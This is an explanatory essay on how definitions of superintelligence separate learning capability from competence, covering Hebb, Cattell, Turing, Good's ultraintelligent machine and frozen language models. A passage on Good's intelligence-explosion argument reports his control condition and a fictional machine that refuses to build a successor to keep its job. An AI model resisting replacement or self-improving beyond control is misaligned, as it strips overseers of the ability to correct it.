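# Learning Capability and Competence in Definitions of Superintelligence

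## What learning capability and competence mean

Superintelligence usually means a system far more intelligent than people. Most definitions, from I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine of 1965 onwards, describe what such a system could do, namely outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. But they rely on the everyday word "intelligence", which covers both learning capability and competence. These tend to occur together in people but need not in machines.

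In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2015) argued for distinguishing learning from competence by contrasting a newborn child with expert programs. A newborn can't speak, count or even grasp things reliably. A chess program beats any infant at chess, and a medical program beats any infant at reading X-rays. Yet the child will learn a language within a few years and could later learn chess, radiology or both, whereas many expert-level programs never improve, however many games they play. It would be odd to call the infant unintelligent, and nearly as odd to call the program unintelligent.

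Learning capability is how quickly, how broadly and how far a system can gain new abilities from a given amount of experience or instruction. Competence is how well a system performs a task now, regardless of how it acquired the ability. A pocket calculator, for example, is highly competent at long division without having learned it.

Definitions of intelligence have long differed on whether it means learning capability, competence, or both. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which is learning capability alone. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined it as "the ability to solve hard problems", which a system could meet even if it had stopped learning. V. A. C. Henmon, another psychologist, included both in his definition, "The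 capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed."

Learning capability itself has parts: speed, breadth and final level. A learner can be strong in one and weak in another. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, cites an experiment in which pigeons learned, in 15 to 30 days, to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy; the pooled verdicts of four birds were on a par with those of specialist pathologists. That is fast learning to a high final level, but it is very narrow, since no amount of training will get a pigeon to write software. Speed and final level can part company too. In the movement experiments of *Between-Trial Forgetting Due to Interference and Time in Motor Adaptation*, people who practised one task with short pauses at first adapted by about 8.7 degrees per trial, and people who alternated between two tasks by about 3.9. Both groups ended at the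 same level. (The difference there lay in the practice schedule, which is a reminder that a measured learning speed belongs to the learner and the teaching together.)

Infants do not learn everything quickly. *Associative learning via eyeblink conditioning differs by age from infancy to adulthood* reports on one of the simplest kinds of learning, in which a person learns to blink at a signal that precedes a puff of air. Among those who learned at all, schoolchildren and adults had levelled off by the end of the first day, while infants were still improving by 47 to 87% on the second. Infants are probably remarkable for the breadth of what they can learn and how far they eventually get, rather than their speed.

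### Learning algorithms, trained models and frozen systems

The distinction between learning capability and competence is unusually clear in machine learning, because engineers treat the learning algorithm and the trained model as separate objects. The algorithm uses data or experience to produce the model, which can then perform tasks without further training.

Suppose a model estimates the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by one number and adding another. Those two numbers are the model's parameters. The learning algorithm starts with arbitrary values, compares the model's estimates with the prices of flats already sold, adjusts both numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. Anyone who has the final two numbers can then estimate the price of a flat without the sales records or the learning algorithm.

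Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn in the same way. *AI Governance Day*, a publication of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes how the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters, or weights, to narrow the difference between the model's predictions and the actual outcomes. The final set of weights gives the model its predictive power. The main difference is the number of parameters. Etzioni writes in *An opinionated glossary of AI* that a leading model has hundreds of billions of parameters, that the biggest have trillions, and that nobody can say what any single one of them does.

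A frozen system is a trained model whose stored parameters do not change while people use it. Developers have practical reasons for freezing a model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains that a released model accumulates test results, a review by people who try to make it misbehave, checks that it works with other software and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one specific set of parameters. Once the parameters change, these documents describe a different model. Providers do release updates, usually every few weeks to months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). They make these changes centrally, and an ordinary conversation with a user does not change the parameters.

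A language model with frozen parameters can still adapt in some ways. Ng imagines a model with fixed parameters and no randomness and calls it "clearly incapable of learning", but this is true only of its parameters. The model can respond differently when its input contains a few worked examples or a page of instructions, an effect researchers call in-context learning. Other software can also store notes and feed them back to the model later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this second method with the frozen language model Mistral Large on 97 tasks, with four attempts at each. Without any memory, 6.4% of attempts succeeded, compared with 10.3% with a store of past experience and 17.0% with a store of instructions. The system of model and notes had learned a little, although the model itself had not changed. The share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded was 3.1% in every condition,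 so the notes did not increase the number of tasks the system could do every time.

Whether a model is frozen depends on how someone uses it. The learning algorithm can train the same file of numbers again, which may improve it. Whether "the AI" can learn can depend on whether the term refers to the algorithm, the frozen file, or the frozen file with a notebook attached.

### A frozen expert and a fast beginner

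Comparing systems by competence can give a very different result from comparing them by learning capability, as an imaginary case shows. A frozen system, F, and a learner, L, take tests marked from 0 to 100 in chemistry and in a second field that is new to both. F scores 95 in chemistry and 10 in the new field, has no notebook, and never changes. L starts at 2 in both fields, and every 100 hours of study in a field halve the gap between its score there and 100. A person also starts at 2 but needs 2,000 hours for each halving.

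L's gap is 98 at the start, so after *t* hours of study in one field L's score is

score = 100 − 98 × 2^(−*t*/100)

and the person's score follows the same formula with 2,000 in place of 100. To pass F in the new field, L has to bring its gap down from 98 to 90, which takes about 12 hours. In chemistry L has to bring the gap down to 5. That is a little over four halvings, or about 429 hours. After 500 hours in either field L is near 97 and the person near 18. The person would pass F as well in the end, after about 246 hours in the new field and roughly 8,600 in chemistry, which is more than four years of full-time work.

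If intelligence means competence, F is more intelligent at first and L is later. If it means learning capability, L is more intelligent from the first minute, even though it can do almost nothing then. On the first morning F wins both tests, by a wide margin in chemistry. If L spends the night on the new field, they win one test each the next day, and after another three weeks L wins both. L's learning capability and F's competence stay the same throughout. Averaging the two fields still gives a ranking that depends on the test date, since F's average is 52.5 and L overtakes it after about 104 hours in each field.

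The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues on related grounds against treating intelligence as a single linear quantity. Excellent results on one type of task don't justify believing that a system has broad ability, and failure at something obvious doesn't show that it lacks it. F's two scores illustrate how performance can differ between tasks. L adds a further complication because its scores also vary with time.

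Learners can't always be ranked even on learning capability alone. Suppose another learner, Q, also starts at 2 but levels off at 60, closing half of the remaining distance to that level every 20 hours. After 100 hours, Q is at 58 and L is at 51, but after 500 hours, Q is at 60 and L is at 97. Q is the better choice for someone who needs passable chemistry by the end of the week, while L is better for someone who needs an expert and can wait. How fast a learner improves also depends on what counts as experience. The example counts hours, but a machine that reads a million pages in an hour might learn a lot per hour and little per page. Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level.

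L gains 49 points in its first 100 hours and only 24.5 in the next 100. Its learning capability hasn't changed, but it has less left to learn. Points gained per hour are therefore a poor measure of learning capability, because they can make a learner who already knows most of the material look slow.

### The two properties in human students

Education researchers address the same problem by estimating a student's initial knowledge and learning rate separately. In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025) followed 462 students, in two successive semesters, through introductory chemistry at two-year colleges, where online courseware logged every practice task. For each student, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer to the number of practice opportunities. The line's starting height is the student's initial knowledge, and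 its slope is the learning rate, which is how much each practice opportunity improves those odds. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of the percentage correct makes gains near the top of the scale easier to compare with gains in the middle.

Students' initial accuracy varied widely, with the middle half starting between 54% and 69% correct in the first semester, but they learned at similar rates. A typical less-prepared student needed about 17 practice opportunities to reach 80% correct, and would have needed about 16 with the learning rate of a typical better-prepared student. So the less-prepared students were behind mainly because they had more to learn. Students who already knew more chemistry did learn slightly faster (a correlation of 0.30 in one semester and 0.40 in the other). Koedinger and colleagues suggest that these students were relearning material they had seen before.

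The finding is limited because the courseware gave hints and immediate feedback, which probably influenced the learning rates, and because people who enrol in the same course are already fairly similar. Still, results from quite different tasks are consistent with it. In the finger-tapping experiment of *Motor Skills Enhance Procedural Memory Formation and Protect against Age-Related Decline*, highly intelligent participants started at a higher level than the rest but learned no faster, while experienced pianists started higher and also learned faster. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* found stable differences between people in working memory and processing speed, but not in how fast they learned a sequence of movements without trying to.

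If people's learning rates are this close together, at least for some kinds of material, that would help explain why people have used one word for both properties. Of two people with similar backgrounds and opportunities, the one who knows more now will usually know more next year. The same inference fails for machines. F's learning rate is zero and L's is twenty times the person's, but an examiner could not have learned this from their first-day chemistry scores.

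### Four combinations

A system can be high or low on each property, which gives four cases. F and L between them fill all four.

| | High competence | Low competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High learning capability** | L in chemistry after 500 hours | L on its first day |
| **Low learning capability** | F in chemistry | F in the new field |

L moves along its row by studying. F is in both lower cells because competence depends on the task, and F is an expert in one field and close to useless in the other. Outside the example, the infant belongs with L on its first day, and the chess program that never improves belongs with F in chemistry. A working scientist who is still learning new methods belongs at the top left. An ordinary thermostat belongs at the bottom right for any task except regulating heat.

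Ng makes much the same distinction. "Synchronic capability" is what an agent can do across a set of concepts at one time, and "diachronic capability" is its ability to move from competence in one set to competence in another. Either can be high while the other is low. Ng defines intelligence as performance and treats speed of learning as a separate dimension, so the model with fixed parameters counts as intelligent in any domain where its answers are consistently right. Under Woodrow's definition, the same model would not count as intelligent.

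The table raises three questions. The first is whether either property implies the other. The example shows only that all four cases are conceivable, and some may be impossible for real systems. A system may be unable to become expert in every field unless it, or something that helped produce it, was a powerful learner. Learning very fast may also require knowing a good deal already, and the small correlation among the chemistry students is slight evidence of this.

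A definition of "superintelligence" could require competence, learning capability, or both. If it requires only competence, L does not qualify on its first day, however fast it learns, but a frozen system would qualify if its scores were far above people's in every field. If it requires only learning capability, no frozen system qualifies, whatever its scores. If it requires both, it excludes L on its first day and all frozen systems.

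First, the choice affects how long a test result stays accurate. An inspector who tests F today knows what F will score next year. But if the inspector tested L on its first day, L would score 2 in chemistry, and after three weeks of studying around the clock it would score 97.

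## Psychologists and Turing on learning and attained ability, 1940 to 1963

Psychologists drew a similar distinction in the early 1940s, more than twenty years before Good defined an ultraintelligent machine. They came to it while trying to explain why many patients still did well on standard intelligence tests after losing parts of their brains. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb tested such patients at the Montreal Neurological Institute from 1937 to 1939, after surgeons had removed brain tissue to stop their epileptic seizures. *The Organization of Behavior* (Hebb, 1949) gives an average IQ of 108 for all the brain-operation cases reported up to 1941, which is above the average for healthy adults. One man scored 160 after losing a prefrontal lobe, graduated with honours and did well at medical school.

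These scores are hard to explain if intelligence depends on an intact brain. Hebb concluded that the tests mostly measured something the patients had acquired before their operations, and that keeping an ability requires less of the brain than acquiring it.

### Early and late brain damage

The Stanford-Binet, then one of the most common intelligence tests, relied heavily on vocabulary, general information, the meaning of proverbs and the repetition of digits. Adults with brain damage outside the speech areas lost little on such questions but much more on unfamiliar puzzles. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) describes a man of 30 who had lost his right temporal lobe to surgery eight years earlier. He scored well above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block patterns. Old age had much the same effect as brain damage, sparing vocabulary more than puzzles.

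People with brain injuries from birth, by contrast, did at least as badly on vocabulary and general information as on other tests. An injury that would hardly affect an adult's vocabulary could therefore prevent a child from ever acquiring a normal one.

Hebb rejected the explanation that disabled children have fewer chances to learn words, partly because twelve people with birth injuries were about as far behind in repeating digits, which takes little schooling, as they were in vocabulary. He was less sure about the possibility that doctors mostly noticed birth injuries when the speech areas were affected, which would mean that the early and late injuries were in different places. But doctors had presumably found some of these patients because of their palsy, and those patients had low verbal scores too. Decades later, the textbook chapter *Brain and behavioural development* still describes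 information about the specific effects of damage during development as scarce.

Hebb explained the pattern with groups of brain cells that he called cell assemblies. When an assembly first forms, a signal needs many nerve fibres to cross from one cell to the next. The connections grow with use, and the signal then needs fewer fibres. An adult who loses some of the fibres may therefore keep the assembly, while an infant with the same loss may never form it. Good later used Hebb's theory in describing his ultraintelligent machine.

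### Hebb's two intelligences

Hebb proposed that the word "intelligence" had two useful meanings. Intelligence A is an innate potential, "the capacity for development", which amounts to having a good brain and a good neural metabolism. Intelligence B is how well the brain functions after development, and it determines a person's average level of performance and understanding. Hebb stressed that these were two meanings of one word, not two coexisting abilities. He thought that much of the dispute over whether experience affects intelligence came from confusing them. Experience can affect only intelligence B, because intelligence A is innate by definition.

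Hebb raised two litters of rats at home as pets that ran about the house, to find out whether early experience has lasting effects. He compared them with 25 rats from the same colony raised in cages. Each rat had to find its way to food in 21 different layouts, and its score was the number of wrong turns. All seven pets finished in the top third, and their standing improved further over the last ten days of testing. Hebb concluded that a richer upbringing had made them better at benefiting from new experience as adults.

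The result was preliminary, and since the pets came from only two litters, they may have inherited some of their advantage. But if Hebb was right, the pets had become better at learning itself. One reason intelligence A differs from learning capability is that experience may raise learning capability, whereas intelligence A is what a system had to begin with. Hebb therefore included an adult's ability to learn in intelligence B, along with comprehension and problem-solving, so intelligence B covers all of an adult's competence and some learning capability.

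### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell published a similar distinction in 1943, between fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is a general ability to see relations between things, whether familiar or new. People use it, for example, to work out how to solve an equation for the first time. It increases until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field, such as those an accountant uses to spot a familiar error in a set of books. People form these habits by using fluid ability but can later apply them without fresh insight. In a draft, Cattell compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living organism once reached.

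Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, describe "investment theory", which proposes that children need fluid ability to accumulate crystallized ability. After early adulthood, fluid ability falls while crystallized ability stays level or rises.

Cattell first tested the theory himself in 1963, when he gave a range of tests to 277 schoolchildren. He used factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between many test scores. He found two general factors, one linked to traditional intelligence tests and the other to tests designed to depend less on culture. Later psychologists developed this work into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis for a 2025 definition of artificial general intelligence. Critics argue that fluid ability is almost indistinguishable from a single factor of general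 intelligence, and that crystallized ability does little to explain why people's scores differ.

Cattell and Hebb disagreed about who had first thought of the division. Brown reconstructed the dispute from their letters. Both men spoke at the American Psychological Association's meeting in Evanston, Illinois, in September 1941, and Hebb had explained his theory to Cattell the evening before. About two and a half weeks later, Cattell sent Hebb two pages on fluid and crystallized ability. Hebb replied that the hypothesis "duplicates my own, in other wording". He had shown a manuscript to several colleagues before the meeting, and one of them, his department head George Humphrey, warned Cattell that publishing without giving credit would damage his reputation. After reading Hebb's papers, Cattell conceded that Hebb had explicitly stated about two-thirds of the theory, and said so in print in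 1943. In 1984, however, he wrote that they had reached the same position independently, Hebb through physiology and Cattell through factor analysis.

Brown concludes that the theory was Hebb's idea under another name, and that psychologists should call it the Hebb-Cattell theory. The letters are good evidence that Hebb had the two-part division first, but they don't show that everything in Cattell's theory came from Hebb. Hebb told Cattell that, until they talked, he had found no way to reconcile general intelligence with his clinical data.

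The two theories also grew further apart. In 1941 Hebb described intelligence A much like fluid ability, as a power that peaks around the beginning of adolescence and then declines. By 1949 he defined it as an innate potential. Cattell's student John Horn later argued that this potential could not be measured through behaviour, whereas psychologists had definite tests for fluid ability.

Horn was right about this difference, but it also means that fluid ability is not learning capability. A typical test of fluid ability counts how many unfamiliar problems a person solves, such as continuing a row of shapes, so it measures competence at solving such problems. The person need not remember anything afterwards or do any better the next day. A frozen system could solve every puzzle without any lasting learning.

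Crystallized ability is closer to competence but narrower, because it excludes solving new puzzles and anything a system can do without having learned it, such as a calculator's long division. Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized ability is therefore one between competence at unfamiliar tasks and competence at practised ones. People who see new relations quickly may well learn quickly too, as investment theory assumes, but this claim about people does not follow from the definitions and needs evidence.

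### Inferring capacity from a test score

A test can only score what someone does. To draw a conclusion about capacity, the examiner also has to know what opportunity the person has had to learn. Children's intelligence tests traditionally used age for this purpose:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

Under the ratio formula, an eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old has an IQ of 125. The child has had only eight years to learn what usually takes ten, so the score can be read as a measure of learning speed, but only if the child had the same opportunities to learn as other children. The formula also fails for adults, because their test performance stops rising with age. It would give a forty-year-old who performs like a typical twenty-year-old an IQ of 50, even though that person did not learn half as fast.

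Hebb thought that psychologists applied the point about opportunity inconsistently. They accepted that the lower average scores of Black Americans did not show lower innate ability, since Black Americans had worse schools and jobs and less access to other things a good income buys. Yet many attributed differences in IQ among white Americans to heredity, although poor white families faced some of the same disadvantages. No two people have identical backgrounds, and nobody knew which parts mattered, so Hebb concluded that intelligence A could sometimes be estimated but never measured.

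He also suggested a simple hypothetical rule, under which people develop until they reach the limit set by heredity or the limit set by their environment, whichever is lower:

intelligence B = min(limit set by intelligence A, limit set by environment)

Suppose a girl's innate potential would let her reach 120 on some scale, but her surroundings limit her to 90. If better schooling raises that limit to 110, she reaches 110, but no schooling can take her past 120. An examiner who measured her perfectly before the better schooling would know only that her potential was at least 90. Hebb's real-life example was immigrant families. Fathers and sons should have the same intelligence A on average, but sons who grew up in the new country often had a much higher intelligence B.

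Cattell had set out the same difficulty as an equation. In 1941 he and two colleagues wrote a person's performance on an intelligence test, *P*, as a sum:

*P* = *G* + *dG* + *c* + *t* + *f* + *fv* + *e* + *K*

Here *G* is innate endowment, *dG* is the effect of the environment on general ability, and *K* covers special abilities. The other terms are familiarity with the culture in which the test is expressed (*c*), familiarity with tests in general (*t*), passing changes such as tiredness (*f*), changes in effort and interest (*fv*), and measurement error (*e*). A test gives only the total, so a high *P* might come from a high *G*, or from an average *G* and a great deal of practice with tests.

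Cattell tried to reduce the influence of culture by designing a test without words, in which worked examples replaced spoken instructions. When he and his colleagues compared the scores of American-born and immigrant children on four tests, his own depended less on culture than all but an older performance test. Even a test that removed *c* completely would leave the other terms.

An examiner can estimate learning capability more directly by controlling the opportunity to learn, for example by teaching everyone the same new material and testing them before and after. The examiner still has to infer learning from the difference between two performances, but no longer has to guess about a person's whole upbringing.

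### Turing's unorganised machine and child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing treated the matter as an engineering problem of how to build something that could develop. *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, starts from the observation that people need suitable education to realise their intellectual potential. Turing suggested that an infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is an "unorganised machine", a network of simple units, connected largely at random, that training can organise to do something useful. He described training such machines with rewards and punishments, in one case until the machine was organised much like the ACE, the computer he had designed for the laboratory.

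Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, rather than trying to simulate an adult mind directly, partly because of the work involved. He guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to hold a convincing conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing.

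Turing divided the history of an adult mind into three parts: its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped the initial state would be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and therefore easy to program. Education would take about as much work as it does for a human child.

Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so he proposed teaching one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it. The experimenter compares machines by learning capability, so a machine that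 begins with more knowledge but learns badly would be a poor choice.

Turing also argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He gave the example of a child who has to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and ends up very sore. He therefore wanted the machine to accept instructions in a symbolic language too, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments it needed. The machine's speed of learning would thus depend on how its teacher communicated with it as well as on the machine itself. Turing left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logic built in.

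Turing argued that a machine could learn while its basic rules stayed fixed, because learning changes other rules that are valid only for a time. He was addressing the apparent paradox that a machine could learn even though its rules are supposed to determine everything it will ever do. Modern machine learning similarly uses a fixed learning algorithm to change a model's parameters.

Turing reported in 1950 that he had taught one child machine "a few things", but said the teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. The philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot identify the machine, which existed only on paper, as one of his unorganised machines of 1948.

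In the imitation game, the test in Turing's 1950 paper, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. The test does not measure how the machine learned or whether it still can. A newly built child machine would fail at once, however good a learner it was, and a machine that passed after its education might never learn anything again. The interrogator could test only as much learning as fits into one conversation, for example by explaining the rules of an invented game and asking the machine and the person to each take a turn.

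Even that would not prove that the machine could learn. In 1956 the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could in principle pass by looking up each reply in a table of every possible conversation. Such a machine would answer correctly about the invented game without having learned anything. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's paper for a later collection, replies that no real machine could store and search such a table, and that Turing was offering a practical criterion for thinking, not a definition. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing said in a 1952 BBC discussion that he didn't want to define thinking and saw no need to agree on a definition.

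Turing valued learning as the practical way to make a machine competent. In a talk from about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he argued that education would "in practice" be essential for producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time. By his estimate, sixty programmers could produce the same adult machine without education, but they would need half a century. At the end of the 1950 paper, he stated his aim that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". A machine could do that whether it had learned its abilities or programmers had written them in.

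## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1965

Turing hoped that machines would one day compete with people in every intellectual field, and the British statistician I. J. Good expected machines to easily surpass them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would design still better machines, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

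The paper began as two talks, one at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the other at a meeting of the engineering society IEEE in January 1963. Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. It came out the next year in the series *Advances in Computers*.

Later writers usually quote only the paragraph in which Good defines the ultraintelligent machine and argues that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. As is typical, the online history entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* omits both the condition at the end of that paragraph and Good's account of how the machine would work. Yet Good wrote far more pages about nerve cells, memory and the meanings of words than about the explosion. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn much as a child does.

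### The definition and the explosion argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This appears to be a definition by competence, with the best person at each activity as the standard.

The argument for an intelligence explosion follows at once. With two steps filled in, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
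2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Good went straight from step 2 to "even better machines". The philosopher David Chalmers supplied steps 4 and 5 in *The Singularity* (2010). If the machine can design a better machine than people can, and people designed it, then it can design a machine better than itself.

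Steps 1 to 3 depend on the machine's competence, not on its ability to learn. The machine is better than people at designing machines because design is one of the activities in which it surpasses them.

Step 6 is the weakest. The new machine has to be better at designing machines in particular, since a successor that is better only at other tasks would end the series. Even if every machine designs a better designer, the gains may shrink. Suppose each generation is 10% better at design than the last, on some suitable scale. After 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as good as the first. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the machines never get more than about 21% better than the first. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no reason to expect steady gains. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits somewhere, and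 thinks human brains are probably nowhere near them.

According to Good, the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that most quotations omit. Good also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would then lose its own job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

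In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. In the 1965 paper, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

### A machine taught like a child

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer and a store of documents under its control. The human cortex has about five billion neurons working at the same time. Electronic parts might be a million times faster than neurons, but he doubted that a machine doing one thing at a time could match the brain at recalling the right memory. He suggested giving many of the artificial neurons a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if their frequencies were close, and rewarding the machine would bring those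 frequencies closer.

Good wrote that the machine would learn from experience, through positive and negative reinforcement, if its designers chose the network's parameters well, and that its instruction "will resemble that of a child". People would do much of the early teaching, so he wanted the machine to have something like sight, touch and artificial limbs, which a human teacher would find easy to understand. It would also need "to handle or to learn to handle" ordinary language, at first so that its teacher could teach it quickly and later so that it could teach the teacher.

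The 1962 essay, which begins with Turing's 1950 paper, describes a route similar to Turing's child machine. Engineers would first build a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard. At many times the cost, they could probably match a human baby, and for a little more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The explosion starts only after this education, because a baby Newton has latent intelligence but can't yet design anything.

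Good thought the earliest learning was the hardest. He considered a baby's first familiarity with objects and speech sounds more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. If so, most of the difficulty in building an ultraintelligent machine would lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape. He also thought size could make up for poor design. A well-designed machine might be "educable to ultra-intelligence" with a billion components, while a carelessly designed one might need ten thousand times as many.

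In Good's learning rule, each connection between artificial neurons has one of a limited number of strengths. When a connection helps make a neuron fire, or helps stop it from firing, it has a small chance of moving up one step. When it goes unused for a certain time, it has a small chance of moving down one step. If a thought used a million connections and the chance were one in a thousand, having the thought once would strengthen about a thousand of them. Good wanted the chances to be small because otherwise the connections would change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

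A machine built this way would change slightly with every use and every period of disuse. Good's definition does not require such change, so a frozen machine could also meet it.

### What Good took from Hebb

The theory behind the network is a modification of Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. In Good's version, an assembly is a large group of neurons that is active together for about half a second and corresponds roughly to one conscious thought. As the assembly breaks up, smaller groups within it stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly fires next. Sometimes these groups set off a combination that has never fired before. The connections between them then strengthen, and a new assembly forms. According to Good, this happens whenever people learn something new or create a new concept.

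Good cited Hebb's 1949 book for the assemblies, the length of a thought and the idea of a mental "set", but he never mentioned the book's distinction between intelligence A and intelligence B. He did know of evidence like Hebb's. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he noted that removing part of a person's cortex may have little noticeable effect, though it tends to reduce general intelligence. Hebb had drawn a lesson about learning from such cases, but Good concluded that the brain works in a partly statistical way, which is a point about how to build a network and not about what "intelligence" means.

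He came closer to the distinction in a passing remark that people sometimes define intelligence as "the ability to adapt to new circumstances". He had a technical problem in mind, which was how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. One of his examples is the pair of words "ferry" and "fare". People can see that these words belong together even if they have never met them together, because "bus" and "fare" do. A machine that only counts how often words occur together would miss this. Good measured the association between two words by taking the logarithm of

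association factor = P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))

Suppose that in a million sentences "bus" occurs in 1,000, "fare" in 500, and both in 50. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in only half a sentence on average, so they occur together 100 times as often as chance would predict, a factor of 100. If "ferry" occurs in 20 sentences and never alongside "fare", counting gives a factor of zero. Good wanted the machine to group words that occur alongside similar words, and to assume that "ferry" and "fare" are as closely associated as "bus" and "fare". Even with a factor of 100, "ferry" and "fare" would share only about one sentence in a million on average, so finding none in this sample isn't surprising.

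The machine handles the new pair by using information it already has about buses. A frozen system could have this competence at an unfamiliar task. But Good expected the network to form its groups of words from experience, so in his design the competence would still depend on earlier learning.

### Randomized chess

Good saw a similar difference between skill and stored answers in chess. He approved of chess programs because they shed light on artificial intelligence and weren't too difficult to write. But a program might sometimes beat a grandmaster only because someone had stored an opening trap in it, which he called "a hollow victory".

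His remedy was randomized chess. Before each game, the players shuffle the white pieces on the first rank, keeping the two bishops on squares of opposite colours, and then set up the black pieces as a mirror image. The general principles of chess still apply, but "mere parrot learning" of openings no longer helps. The number of arrangements is

4 × 4 × 6! / (2! × 2!) = 16 × 180 = 2,880

One bishop can stand on any of four light squares and the other on any of four dark ones. The other six pieces can fill the remaining squares in 720 orders, but swapping the two knights or the two rooks makes no difference, which leaves 180 orders and 2,880 arrangements in all. Reflecting an arrangement from left to right gives another that plays the same way if nobody castles. No arrangement is its own reflection, since the king always lands on a different file. Counting each mirrored pair once gives 1,440,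 which is Good's figure.

*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) reports that the Dutch enthusiast Philip Julius van Zuylen van Nijevelt proposed shuffling the pieces as early as 1792 to restore creative play. The version that Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996 also requires the king to stand between the rooks. Only 960 of the 2,880 arrangements meet this condition, hence the modern name Chess960.

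Good's test makes stored answers harder to rely on but does not rule them out. A programmer with enough storage could prepare openings for all 1,440 arrangements, though in 1965 this would have taken a lot of magnetic tape. The test also depends on the programmer not having prepared for it.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) effectively ran Good's test. They trained a neural network of 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from ordinary chess, each labelled with the move the chess engine Stockfish preferred. The network chose its moves without searching ahead. On ordinary positions it hadn't trained on, its moves were always legal and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. On the shuffled starting positions of Chess960, 96% of its moves were legal and 23% matched Stockfish's first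 choice.

Some of this fall probably comes from the positions themselves, because many opening moves are about equally good and even a strong player will often differ from Stockfish's first choice. A player choosing at random among the 20 or so legal moves would match it about 5% of the time. The network therefore had more than parrot learning, although it played whole games of Chess960 less well than programs that search ahead.

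General-purpose language models can propose illegal chess moves far more often in random positions than in common ones. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compared 500 positions that are common in master games with 500 made by putting pieces on random squares. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves 0.2% of the time in the common positions and 51.6% of the time in the random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2% and 72.0%. A random position may be harder to play well, but the rules are the same, so a player who has fully grasped them shouldn't break them more often there.

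The rates probably exaggerate the weakness. Pleiss and colleagues ran both models in March 2026 at their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5, which they also tested, made far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned for longer. They also counted answers in invalid chess notation as illegal. These made up 14.4% of Claude's answers across all positions.

The same experiment included Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that had trained by playing against itself. It made no illegal moves in any position and on average played well even in the random ones. Its network doesn't change during a game, so it would pass Good's test without learning anything. Randomized chess can distinguish skill from stored answers, but it doesn't show whether a player is still learning. To find that out, an examiner would have to let the players practise one new arrangement for a week and see which of them improved.

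### Is learning an intellectual activity?

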